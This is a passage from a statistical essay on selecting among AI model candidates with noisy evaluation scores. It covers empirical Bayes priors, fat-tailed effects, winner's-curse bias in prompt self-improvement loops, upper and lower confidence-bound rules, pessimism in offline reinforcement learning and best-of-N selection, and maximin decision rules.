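The best-documented priors come from *A/B tests*, in which a company randomly assigns users to the existing version of a product or a changed one. A large company runs thousands of these tests a year. If past results have a standard deviation of 2.8 points and each has a standard error of 2, the true effects have a variance of about $2.8^2-2^2\approx 4$, so $s$ is about 2. Estimating the prior from data in this way is called *empirical Bayes*. A developer with scores for many earlier checkpoints could do the same, but three candidates are too few to estimate the prior well. Estimating $m$ from A, B and C alone, with $s$ fixed at 2, gives 79.7 with a standard error of 1.6, which favours B but doesn't firmly rule out a mean below 76.7.

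In *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman and Van den Bulte (2022) analysed 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform and estimated that about 70% of the true effects were zero. Between 18 and 25% of the results that were significant at the 5% level came from changes with no effect. They advise analysts to consider testing several variations in two stages instead of relying on a single comparison.

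The records used to build the prior must include failures. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) reports simulations in which an analyst built the prior only from past winners. False positives occurred in about 20% of experiments, compared with about 7% under the correct prior, and adding more past winners didn't help. A buyer who knows only the AI models that developers chose to release has the same problem.

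A few extreme results can also badly distort an estimated prior. In Burson and Kessler's simulations, replacing 5 of 1,000 test results with extreme values raised the estimated prior variance more than tenfold. For one metric at Amazon, the estimated standard deviation varied by a factor of more than 50 between half-year periods. An inflated $s$ puts nearly all the weight on the raw scores and so brings back the highest-score rule. To prevent this, Burson and Kessler give less weight to any result more than 15 standard deviations from what the fitted model predicts. This affected fewer than 0.1% of tests and reduced the variation between periods from a factor of more than 50 to less than 2. But an extreme result may be a data error or a real breakthrough, and a company running thousands of tests often can't tell which.

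### Fat tails

Some records contain too many breakthroughs for a normal prior to fit them well. A draft of the best-known study, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), fitted a Student's t-distribution to about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing. This distribution resembles the normal but gives extreme values much more probability. The estimated tails were so fat that the variance of the true effects would be infinite. In that case there is no stable $s$ to estimate, and the figure a company calculates depends on which outliers it happens to have seen.

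Under a fat-tailed prior, the chooser shrinks modest gains hard, because most changes do very little, and barely shrinks enormous ones, because a real breakthrough explains them better than luck does. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, calculated the gain needed to justify a launch under a prior close to the Bing estimates. The table sets their thresholds beside those that the formula above gives for a normal prior with roughly the same mean and variance as the Bing data:

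| Cost of launching, as an equivalent loss in quality | None | 0.01% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required gain in standard errors, fat-tailed prior | 0.47 | 2.39 | 3.61 |
| Required gain in standard errors, normal prior | 0.08 | 1.20 | 5.69 |

With the fat-tailed prior the chooser is stricter about modest gains and more willing to believe very large ones.

A mixture of normal distributions has a similar effect and is easier to compute. *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (Pananos, 2026) proposes one as an alternative to the default prior at Datadog, a software company. The default is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5%, so true effects beyond 20% should occur about once in 16,000 tests. Pananos sees effects of that size too often for noise to explain them all. For the three candidates, suppose that 80% of true values come from a normal distribution with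 a standard deviation of 1 point and 20% from one with a standard deviation of 4, both centred on the prior mean. The overall standard deviation is still 2. With a mean of 78, B's lead over A shrinks from 0.6 points to 0.1. With a mean of 76, A still wins, but if B had scored 86, its expected value would be 84 under the mixture, compared with 81 under the normal prior.

The tails also affect how to divide a testing budget. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that it is best to run a few large tests when the tails are thin and many small ones when the tails are very fat. With very fat tails, most of the total value comes from rare, huge improvements, which small tests can detect even though they can't detect subtle ones.

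### When the chooser decides again and again

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) is the most direct test of these ideas on language models. A model starts with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, it sees four of its failures and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores them on the same *selection set* of 16, 64 or 256 items every round. Under *greedy acceptance*, the best-scoring version replaces the incumbent whenever it scores higher, which is the highest-score rule with the incumbent as one of the candidates. Another 600 held-out items are used to measure the actual effect of each change.

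Most experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics). In runs where Hu and Tang measured every proposal on the held-out items, the first rewrite often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4 to 39% of proposals improved on the incumbent, and the average proposal lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task. Some rewrites caused very large drops, so the fat tail here was on the harmful side.

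A chooser who knows this should demand a large gain from a small test. For the smaller model on TREC, a pilot study put the mean effect of later proposals at -9.4 points and the spread at 7.1. With a typical rate of disagreement between two instructions, the noise in a measured gain is about 8 points on 16 items and 2 points on 256. The formula then gives thresholds of about 12 points and 0.7 points. (This treats the candidates' errors as independent, although all four share the incumbent's error.)

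Hu and Tang then ran a pre-registered study, testing each rule eight times on each of four combinations of model and task. After greedy loops with 16 selection items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on held-out data. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, the reported gain with 16 items was 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Larger selection sets produced better instructions on TREC, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but produced no detectable improvement on GSM8K.

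Reported gains were also too high with newer models and better software. In eight runs with Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction and using 16 items, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were -1.5 and 0.2. When the prompt optimizer GEPA was started from a strong prompt with 16 validation items, the reported gain was 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. Scoring only the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removes the bias from a loop's reported gain. This adds a tenth to the compute for a 16-item loop and cuts the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as the average real gain.

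The study also compared greedy acceptance with stricter rules. The *Bayes gate* accepts the proposal with the highest posterior mean if both that mean and the measured gain are positive, using a prior from a pilot. *Select-then-confirm* picks a winner on half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. Hu and Tang tested the rules on whole runs and, in a separate exploratory analysis, on single decisions with fresh items. The results with 16 items were:

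| Rule | Average effect of one decision, in points | Final gain of whole runs compared with greedy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | -0.47 | 0 |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 | -1.6 ± 1.2 |
| Bayes gate | +0.28 | -2.1 ± 1.1 |
| 5% significance test | +0.06 | about -5 |

The stricter rules did better on single decisions, but that advantage didn't carry over to whole runs, where none beat greedy acceptance. The Bayes gate and select-then-confirm fell short by margins small enough to be chance, so the study doesn't show that greedy acceptance is better than either.

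One likely reason is that reusing the selection set already makes greedy acceptance stricter. Suppose the incumbent has a true accuracy of 60% but scored 70% by luck. A new version with a true accuracy of 65% and average luck will score 65% on the same items, and the loop will reject it. The incumbent's luck has created a 10-point threshold, and a Bayes gate that assumes fresh items adds another. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. Accepted changes after the first overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points that Hu and Tang's model implies for fresh items. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. In one small experiment, greedy loops accepted twice as many changes when they drew fresh items every round, but their real gain was smaller (14.4 points against 21.3).

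The threshold formula also maximises only the expected gain of the current round. In a loop, an accepted change becomes the starting point for later proposals, so rejecting a real improvement can also lose later gains that would have built on it. A harmful change does less lasting damage if a later round replaces it. For the smaller model on TREC, the Bayes gate accepted 3 fewer harmful changes than greedy acceptance over eight runs, but also 7 fewer harmless or helpful ones.

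The prior may also have been wrong. The gate's worst result was on GSM8K, where it used a prior from a single pilot run and ended 5.7 points below greedy acceptance. In the single-decision analysis, a prior from a different model on the same task still worked fairly well. A prior from a different task avoided the losses that greedy acceptance had on small tests, but did no better than an ordinary significance test.

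These experiments changed only the models' instructions, and the largest model writing the instructions had 27 billion parameters, so the balance could differ for agents or for changes to a model's weights. Releasing A, B or C is a simpler case, because the release is permanent and no later round will build on it. The chooser can compare posterior means directly if they trust the prior enough to say whether its mean is above or below 76.7.

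## When should a chooser use the upper bound, and when the lower?

A chooser without a prior they trust can use confidence bounds, which need only the scores and their standard errors. Statisticians recommend the upper or the lower bound depending mainly on whether the chooser gets another try.

### One formula for three rules

Let $x$ be a candidate's score and $e$ its standard error. All three rules choose the candidate with the highest value of

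$$x+\alpha e$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, this is the highest-score rule. A negative $\alpha$ gives the lower-bound rule, and a positive $\alpha$ gives the upper-bound rule. With two standard errors in either direction, each rule picks a different candidate:

| Candidate | Standard error | Lower bound ($\alpha=-2$) | Score ($\alpha=0$) | Upper bound ($\alpha=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | **78** | 79 | 80 |
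| B | 2 | 77 | **81** | 85 |
| C | 4 | 72 | 80 | **88** |

As $\alpha$ rises, the choice changes from A to B at -1.33 and from B to C at 0.5. A chooser who ranks by the one-sided 95% lower bound, 1.645 standard errors below the score, takes A. One who ranks by the 90% bound, 1.28 standard errors below, takes B, which leads by less than 0.1 points. In a close case like this one, the choice can therefore depend on which conventional confidence level the chooser uses.

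Like shrinkage, the lower-bound rule usually counts against noisy candidates. But shrinkage can also raise a score, while the lower bound always subtracts two standard errors. This difference can lead to a worse choice. If the chooser had considered all true values equally likely before the tests, B would now have an 83% chance of being better than A, and choosing A would give up 2 points in expectation. The lower-bound rule therefore needs a justification other than its similarity to shrinkage.

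### Equal testing removes the disagreement

If all three candidates had a standard error of 2, their lower bounds would be 75, 77 and 76 and their upper bounds 83, 85 and 84. B would win under every rule, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change their order. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) likewise argue that subtracting a large constant from every estimate, which they call blind pessimism, achieves nothing.

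On pass-or-fail tests, equal numbers of tasks give nearly equal standard errors. With 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.82 points at a pass rate of 79% and 1.79 at 80%. All entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard attempt the same 500 tasks, so ranking them by lower bounds would give the same order as ranking them by score, except perhaps for scores extremely close to 0 or 100%. The sign of $\alpha$ matters when testing is uneven, for example when a new model competes with an incumbent that has years of records, or when some candidates were too expensive to test at length. (The two signs also give developers opposite reasons to test more or less.)

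### What each rule can lose

Suppose the chooser has an error bound $b_i$ for each candidate $i$, such that its true value $v_i$ lies within $b_i$ of its score $x_i$. Let $*$ be the best candidate and $\ell$ the one with the highest lower bound. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
v_*-v_\ell &\le v_*-(x_\ell-b_\ell) \\
&\le v_*-(x_*-b_*) \\
&\le 2b_*
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because $\ell$ is worth at least its lower bound, the second because no other candidate has a higher lower bound, and the third because the best candidate's score understates its value by at most $b_*$. So the lower-bound choice is worse than the best candidate by at most twice the best candidate's error bound, however noisy the other scores are. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give this proof in a footnote to *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and believe the result was already folklore.

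Similar steps show that the upper-bound choice loses at most twice the error bound of the candidate *chosen*, and the highest-score choice at most the sum of the two bounds. Taking two standard errors as the bound gives 1 point for A, 4 for B and 8 for C. Before seeing the scores, the chooser can therefore work out the largest possible loss:

| If the best candidate is | Lower-bound rule | Highest-score rule | Upper-bound rule |
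|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 16 |
| B | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| C | 16 | 12 | 8 |

The lower-bound rule protects a chooser when the best candidate has had a long test, and the upper-bound rule does so when that candidate has had a short one. Neither rule has the smallest figure in every row.

These guarantees require all the error bounds to hold at once. Each two-standard-error interval contains the true value about 95% of the time, but all three do so only about 87% of the time if the errors are independent. With 24 candidates this falls to 33%, and the chooser would need to extend each interval to about 3.1 standard errors on either side of the estimate to get back to 95%. The bounds also cover only sampling error, so a lower bound is not a worst case for other kinds of error.

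### Why optimism pays when the chooser can try again

In a *bandit problem*, someone repeatedly picks one of several options and sees how it does. The upper-bound rule suits this setting because the loss in each round is at most twice the error bound of the option in use, and using an option shrinks its error bound. The chooser can therefore lose a lot only while the value of the option in use is still very uncertain.

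Suppose the chooser picks C for its upper bound of 88 and runs it on 900 more tasks. If C is really worth 76, its combined score will fall to about 76.4 and its upper bound to about 79, well below B's 85, so the chooser will switch to B. If A is worth 79, trying C will have caused about 27 more failures than running A would have, and the loss from C ends with the switch. If C is instead worth 84, its upper bound will settle near 86, and the chooser will keep it and gain 5 points over A for as long as the system stays in use.

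A chooser using the lower bound would start with A, confirm that it is worth about 79, and have no reason to try anything else. C's lower bound would stay at 72 because nobody was using C, so the chooser would never discover that it is worth 84.

Even in repeated problems, an optimistic rule doesn't always do better. *Online Causal Configuration for Networked Systems via Doubly Robust Steady-State Learning* (2026) compares two rules for repeatedly choosing a network's configuration, an optimistic one and a greedy one that takes the highest current estimate. The simulations covered 18 combinations of noise, measurement budget and gap between the best two configurations. The optimistic rule had lower average regret in 12 of them, including all those with the smallest gap, and the greedy rule in the other 6. The greedy rule did better when the gap was largest and the noise lowest, presumably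 because the estimates already identified the best configuration and further exploration was unnecessary.

When the release is permanent, the chooser may still learn that C was a mistake but can't act on it. The argument for optimism then no longer applies, because risking a bad pick no longer yields useful information. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, adapt a method for repeated problems to this case by flipping the sign of its uncertainty bonus, which makes it a penalty. But the lack of a reason for optimism doesn't by itself justify pessimism, since the chooser could also set $\alpha$ to zero.

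### Staged rollouts

A staged rollout is partly a repeated problem, and we can work out whether a trial is worth running. Under the earlier prior, with a mean of 76 and a standard deviation of 2, A has the highest expected value. Before settling on A, the chooser could run B or C on 1,000 real tasks and switch to it if the result is good enough.

| Candidate on trial | Expected extra failures during the trial | Expected gain on each later task, in points | Later tasks needed to repay the trial |
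|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | 0.27 | about 1,200 |
| C | 20 | 0.05 | about 40,000 |

A trial is valuable because it might change the decision. Both trials would be worth running for a widely used product, but B's has a much higher expected value. Under the upper-bound rule, the chooser would have tried C first, because the rule ignores the prior and the number of later tasks. The rule is a convenient substitute for this calculation when the chooser has no prior, but a poor one when they have one.

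The chooser must also be able to learn from a trial and reverse it. Monitoring must reveal failures while the trial is still small, as it did in OpenAI's limited internal release. Withdrawing an agent doesn't restore files it has deleted, so some failures are irreversible even in a trial with 1% of users.

It makes sense to be adventurous about which candidates to test and cautious about which to release widely. *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to shops' restocking policies. A language model writes new policies, and the system replays each one on recent demand data. Replaying a bad policy does almost no harm, so the search can be wide. At each update, the system adopts a new policy only if it can certify it against a reference policy using a confidence interval. Otherwise, the reference policy remains the default. The new policies won 83% of comparisons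 with established ones on synthetic data and 67% on real retail data, although these figures reflect the whole system and not just the certification step. Huang and colleagues also distinguish gains in replay from gains in deployment, because future demand can differ from past demand.

### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Most of the theory of pessimistic choice comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns how to act from a fixed record of past actions and their results, without being able to try new actions. Typical examples are records of medical treatment and human driving, where experiments can be expensive or dangerous.

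The program estimates how good each action is in each situation and would normally take the action with the highest estimate. Some actions may appear in the record thousands of times and others once, so the optimizer's curse makes the program more likely to overrate and choose the rare ones. The errors also build up over a sequence of decisions, because an action's estimated value includes the best estimated value at the next step, which is probably too high as well.

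Buckman and colleagues illustrate the problem with 1,000 actions that each either succeed or fail. The first succeeds 99% of the time and has 10,000 recorded attempts. Each of the other 999 succeeds 1% of the time and has one recorded attempt. At least one of the bad actions almost certainly succeeded on its only attempt, which gives it a perfect score, while the good action almost certainly failed at least once. The highest-score rule therefore picks a bad action nearly every time.

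A lower bound fixes this, but not if it comes from the usual standard-error formula, which gives zero for a perfect score and so leaves the lucky action's lower bound at 100%. Buckman and colleagues suggest using a concentration inequality instead. The usual one subtracts a margin that depends only on the number of attempts, and with a single attempt it puts the 95% lower bound below zero.

Their general result explains why overestimates do more damage than underestimates. Let $w$ be the option with the highest score. For any scores and any true values,

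$$v_*-v_w\le \min_i\big[(v_*-v_i)+(v_i-x_i)\big]+\max_i\,(x_i-v_i)$$

The minimum is small if at least one good option has a score that isn't much too low, but the maximum is small only if no option has a score that is much too high. One large overestimate among thousands of options is therefore enough to cause a bad choice. Subtracting a full error bound from each score removes the maximum but makes the underestimates worse.

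Buckman and colleagues argue that real problems usually resemble the case with 1,000 actions, because most ways of acting are bad and the record contains little information about most of them. In their experiments with a small grid world and four simple video games, unpenalised learning did well when the recorded player had tried many different actions and badly when that player had been nearly perfect. Pessimistic learning imitated a good player and improved somewhat on a more varied one. In the game Freeway, however, pessimistic learning barely improved on the recorded play, while unpenalised learning was nearly optimal for some of the more varied records.

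The video-game experiments used a cruder penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour because the researchers had no good way to measure a neural network's uncertainty. That penalty doesn't shrink as the record grows, so the program may never find the best way of acting, even with unlimited data. A chooser who demands the same large margin over the incumbent after 10,000 tasks as after 100 makes a similar mistake, unless the margin is meant to cover the cost of switching.

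Jin and colleagues extend the twice-the-bound result to sequences of decisions. The loss from their pessimistic method is at most twice the total uncertainty along the path that the best policy would take, and gaps in the record elsewhere don't affect this limit. For a standard class of problems with linear structure, they also prove that no method can have a much better worst case, and so they call pessimism "minimax optimal".

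*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) compares choosing actions by estimated value with choosing them by that value minus 0.75 standard deviations, on a benchmark where the data cover one action poorly. With the least data, the unpenalised rule chose that action 49% of the time and the penalised rule 23%, and the penalty raised average performance by 0.053. With the most data, the rules chose it 2% and 0.1% of the time, and the gain was only 0.004. The benefit came from avoiding the poorly covered action, so the penalty made little difference once the data were good enough that neither rule chose it often.

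### Does the theory favour pessimism?

Xiao and colleagues dispute the conclusion that pessimism is optimal. They study the simplest version of the problem, which a chooser with A, B and C also faces. It has several options, a fixed number of observations of each, and a single decision. Their rules add $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$ to the average of an option's $n$ observations. This is the same index as above, up to a constant, if single observations are equally noisy for all options.

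Whatever rule the chooser uses, the worst-case expected regret is at least a constant divided by $\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of observations of the least-tested option. Every index rule whose $\alpha$ is within the usual confidence limits, whether positive, negative or zero, has a worst-case regret within a logarithmic factor of this bound. This is because the least-tested option may be excellent but look poor, which hurts the pessimist, or be poor but look excellent, which hurts the optimist. The earlier table of largest losses shows this on a small scale, with maximum entries of 16, 12 and 16 for the three rules. Pessimism is minimax optimal, but optimism and the highest-score rule nearly are too.

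The rules differ on particular problems. Xiao and colleagues derive a bound on each rule's regret, and the bounds are small under different conditions:

| Rule | Its regret bound is small when |
|---|---|
| Lower bound | at least one good option has had a long test |
| Upper bound | every option worse than some good one has had a long test |
| Highest score | a good option and every option worse than it have had long tests |

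The condition for the lower bound is the easiest to meet. To measure how much easier, Xiao and colleagues suppose that $m$ of $k$ options, picked at random, have unlimited data and the rest have one observation each. The lower-bound rule then has a smaller regret bound than the upper-bound rule with probability at least

$$1-\frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}$$

The fraction is the chance that the well-tested options are exactly the $m$ worst. With two options and one long test, the probability is at least 1/2, so neither rule has an advantage. With three options and one long test, it is at least 2/3, and with ten options and five long tests, it is over 99%.

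This compares bounds rather than actual regret, so Xiao and colleagues also ran simulations. With two options, the upper-bound and lower-bound rules were each best on half the problems. With more options, they drew random sets of true values and gave long tests to a random half or quarter of the options. The share of problems on which the lower-bound rule beat both other rules quickly approached 100% as the number of options grew.

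Each rule also did best on problems constructed to favour it. With 100 options, the lower-bound rule did best when 30% of the data was on the best option or on the tenth best. The upper-bound rule did best when the best option, or the ten best, had almost no data and the rest was spread evenly over the others.

The amount of testing an AI system receives is seldom random. If a team drops weak checkpoints early and keeps testing the strong ones, the more heavily tested checkpoints will tend to be better, which favours the lower bound. A buyer comparing last year's model, which has a long record, with a barely tested new one may face the opposite pattern, because new models are usually better. Even then, a prior with a higher mean for newer models would work better than the upper bound, which would also raise the scores of old models that have barely been tested.

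Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can come close to the best possible performance on every problem, as some rules do in repeated trials. Suppose there are two options and two mirror-image problems, with option 1 better in the first and option 2 better in the second. A rule that leans towards option 1 will do extremely well on the first problem and worse on the second. No rule can match, on both problems, the rule that leans towards the better option. On at least one of them, the ratio of its regret to that rule's regret grows without limit as the data increase.

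The theorem is correct but less alarming than it sounds. The ratio is enormous because both regrets are close to zero. In the construction, with 100 observations of the less-tested option, the highest-score rule chooses wrongly less than one time in a million. A chooser has little reason to care that a biased rule would have been wrong even less often. The theorem rules out one way of showing that a rule is best, but it has little bearing on how much a chooser stands to lose.

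Finally, they give a criterion under which pessimism does win. It divides the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value when it is already known which option is best. That difficulty is roughly $1/\sqrt{n_*}$, where $n_*$ is the number of observations of the best option. By this measure the lower-bound rule is within a logarithmic factor of optimal, while the other two rules can be arbitrarily bad. For example, suppose there are two options, and the worse one, whose value is lower by 0.1, has a single observation. As observations of the best option accumulate, the difficulty shrinks toward zero but the upper-bound rule's regret never falls below 0.05, so the ratio grows without limit.

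The criterion partly assumes the answer, because it treats failing to choose a well-documented best option as a serious failure and failing to choose an undocumented one as excusable. A regulator who must defend decisions from the written record may well want this, but a company that only wants the best product has less reason to.

A chooser with a trustworthy prior needs neither bound. The value of the best candidate doesn't depend on which one the chooser picks, so picking the candidate with the highest posterior mean minimises expected regret. Any further penalty for uncertainty can't reduce that regret. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) calls reliance on lower confidence bounds "inherently flawed" when the aim is low Bayesian regret. For options whose rewards are linear in known features, it proposes directly minimising an upper bound on that regret, and reports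 tighter guarantees and better results than the lower-bound approach.

### A penalty can be too large

The proofs allow any valid error bound, however loose, but a loose bound makes for a bad choice. Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, tested this on programs that decide which questions to ask before making a prediction. There were five candidate policies for asking questions, and a statistical model fitted to data predicted how well each would do. Sengupta compared three ways of choosing:

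- Greedy choice takes the policy with the highest predicted value.
- Pessimistic choice subtracts an error bound from each prediction first.
- Validation selection runs every policy on a separate set of real cases and takes the one that does best.

Greedy choice found the best policy in 107 of the 108 combinations of settings where the model was fitted to data from the right source. Pessimistic choice did worse by 0.25 on average, on a scale where a correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one scores -1. With eight times as much validation data for estimating the error bounds, the gap was still 0.10. The bound grew with the complexity of the policy, so subtracting it led pessimistic choice to select the simplest policy, whether or not that policy was good.

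In another 108 combinations, the model was fitted to data from a different source, so its predictions were less reliable. Pessimism now reduced the average regret from 0.029 to 0.016, although the intervals included zero after correction for multiple comparisons. In both conditions, validation selection had an average regret of at most 0.003 and found the best policy in 98 to 108 of the 108 combinations, depending on the setting.

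A further test used 20 policies for identifying an object by asking a language model yes-or-no questions. Greedy choice twice picked a policy fitted to the answers of a different model family. Those policies identified 14.0% and 16.2% of objects, while the best ones identified 54.1% and 39.2%. Pessimism with exact error bounds chose policies that identified 54.1% and 30.6%, but exact bounds require knowing the truth. With bounds estimated from 111 cases, the penalty was between 6.0 and 7.2 for every policy, although scores range only from 0 to 1, so it was useless for choosing between them.

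Sengupta also proved in Lean, a proof-checking language, that the twice-the-bound guarantee holds and that neither greedy nor pessimistic choice is always better. In the experiments, the guarantees held in every case, but the pessimistic rule still often chose badly.

Validation selection is the highest-score rule applied to direct tests. Every candidate was tested on the same real cases, so a penalty could do little to improve the choice. The result supports spending effort on running A, B and C on the same realistic tasks rather than on refining a penalty for uneven tests. Sengupta sees a narrower role for the error bound, since it also covers situations missing from the validation cases.

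### Choosing answers with a learned reward model

Developers also use pessimism to choose between a language model's answers. In *best-of-N* selection, the model writes $N$ answers to a question and a *reward model*, trained to predict how good an answer is, picks the one with the highest score. Accuracy often falls when $N$ grows beyond some point, because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those in its training data, and a larger batch contains more strange answers that it overrates.

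Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unusual answers. They train a small network on typical answers to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of each one. The network's error is larger on answers unlike those it has seen, so it serves as a measure of uncertainty. Exploration methods for repeated problems add the same kind of error as a bonus, to steer a program towards unfamiliar situations. Yu and colleagues reverse the sign, as Jin and colleagues did.

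They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The small network saw only answers to GSM8K training problems. With 512 answers to choose from, accuracy was as follows:

| Choice based on | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
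| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K the reward model's accuracy had peaked at 79.3% with fewer answers, so the penalty prevented the decline and improved on the peak. But in the last row, choosing the least strange answer and ignoring the reward model did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two. Much of the benefit may therefore come from favoring typical answers, which are often right, rather than from correcting the reward model's mistakes. The experiment is also a harsh test of the reward model, whose choices on BigBench-Hard were almost all wrong.

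The measure of uncertainty matters as much as the decision to penalise it. When Yu and colleagues trained the small network to reproduce the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 answers reached at most 74.9%. They also criticise a 2025 method by Audrey Huang and others as too conservative. That method keeps the chosen answers close to the model's usual output, so it penalises all unusual answers alike, including those that are unusual because they are better. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a theoretical analysis of learned reward models, bases its penalty on how rarely the training data contain the choices that a policy would make. If the data contain none of those choices, the guarantee is meaningless, because no penalty can make up for the missing data.

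The chooser still has to decide how large the penalty should be. On GSM8K, giving it a fifth of the total weight raised accuracy only from 71.2% to 72.5%, while the best result, 81.0%, came with a weight of four fifths. Buckman and colleagues point out that tuning a penalty requires trying out the resulting choices, which someone with a fixed record can't do. Yu and colleagues could compare weights because they knew the correct answers to the test problems. A developer could tune the weight on such problems and use it elsewhere, but the best setting may not carry over. The combination beat the penalty alone on GSM8K but not on the other two sets of tasks.

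## What does choosing by the worst case protect against, and what does it cost?

Subtracting an error bound protects a chooser against bad luck in the tests. A chooser may also worry about what kind of work the candidate will face after release. B's score of 81 averages results that run from 88 on the first suite to 72 on the third, and nobody may know which suite real use will resemble. Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1940s, proposed a rule for people who have no probabilities to attach to such scenarios. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, writes $w(c,s)$ for the value of option $c$ in scenario $s$. The *maximin rule* then selects the option whose lowest value is highest:

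$$\max_c \min_s w(c,s)$$

If the three suites are the scenarios, the lowest values are 78 for A, 72 for B and 68 for C, so the chooser takes A.

If the suite results are accurate, A will score at least 78 on any mixture of the three kinds of work, because no weighted average of 80, 79 and 78 can fall below 78. But A will score 8 points lower than B, and 10 lower than C, if most of the work resembles the first suite.

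The suite results are noisy too, so the lowest of them tends to be too low for the same reason that the highest tends to be too high. Suppose a candidate's true pass rate is 80% on every suite. With C's 100 tasks split into three suites, its lowest result will average about 74%. With A's 6,600 tasks, it will average about 79%. With 100 tasks split into ten suites of ten, it will average about 59%. Applying maximin to raw suite results therefore penalises short tests as well as uneven performance, and the penalty grows with the number of suites.

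### The lower bound as a worst case

The lower-bound rule is maximin with a different list of scenarios. Suppose the chooser counts as possible every true value within $k$ standard errors of a candidate's score. The worst of these is $k$ standard errors below the score, so the maximin choice is the candidate with the highest lower bound. Xiao and colleagues note that people also call this the "distributionally robust" choice. The answer depends on how widely the chooser draws the set:

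| True values counted as possible | Worst case for A | Worst case for B | Worst case for C | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the score itself | 79 | 81 | 80 | B |
| Within 1 standard error | 78.5 | 79 | 76 | B |
| Within 2 standard errors | 78 | 77 | 72 | A |
| Anything from 0 to 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No preference |

The rule in the last row can make testing pointless. Suppose everyone knows that the incumbent is worth 75, while a new candidate could be worth anything from 0 to 100. However strict a testing procedure is, if it adopts candidates that score well enough, some candidate worth less than 75 has a small chance of passing. The procedure's worst expected value is therefore below 75, while never adopting anything guarantees 75. A chooser who applies maximin to the whole procedure will therefore keep the incumbent whatever the tests show. As Manski recounts, the statistician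 Leonard Savage called the criterion "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 because it can have this result. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that a maximin chooser can also do no better than ignore the data in a large class of problems where even unlimited data would leave the options' values partly unknown.

The lower-bound rule avoids this problem because the chooser rules out extreme true values after seeing the scores. This weakens the guarantee, because some true values will lie outside their intervals.

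### When the worst case deserves the attention

Wald recommended the rule for cases where no prior exists or nobody knows it. A developer releasing a new kind of agent may have no idea what share of users will bring it work like suite 3. Records from the incumbent may not help if people will use the new system differently. An expected value would then rest on weights the developer made up.

Irreversible harm makes a mistake about those weights more serious. A company that makes hundreds of small release decisions can accept some bad ones because the good ones will make up for them, but if it releases a model for anyone to download, it cannot correct that mistake later. Irreversibility alone doesn't require maximin, though, because the expected value already counts the harm in full if the chooser knows how likely it is and can say how bad it would be.

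The argument is most straightforward when an adversary picks the scenario. Suppose that the suites are three types of attack on a chatbot's safeguards, and that the scores are the percentages of attacks the chatbot resists. An attacker who can try all three types will settle on the one that works best, so C's 90% on the first suite is no protection. If a share $f$ of use comes from such attackers and the rest is spread evenly over the suites, the expected scores are

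$$A: 79-f \qquad B: 81-9f \qquad C: 80-12f$$

A is the best choice when $f$, the share of use that is hostile, is above one quarter. If 1% of use is hostile, B leads A by 1.9 points, unless a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary failure.

### What maximin leaves out

The best-known objection comes from the economist John Harsanyi, replying to the philosopher John Rawls's use of maximin in a theory of justice. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and a much better one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, a maximin chooser takes the dull job, no matter how safe flying is or how good the other job is. Harsanyi concluded that the principle leads to absurd decisions and that people should maximise expected utility instead.

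The same problem appears on a smaller scale in the three suites. Let $p$ be the share of use that resembles suite 3, with the rest divided evenly between the other two. A is 6 points better than B on suite 3 and 6 points worse on average on the other two, so A is the better choice only if $p$ is above one half. A maximin chooser would take A even if $p$ were one in a thousand, and the average score would then be almost 6 points lower than with B.

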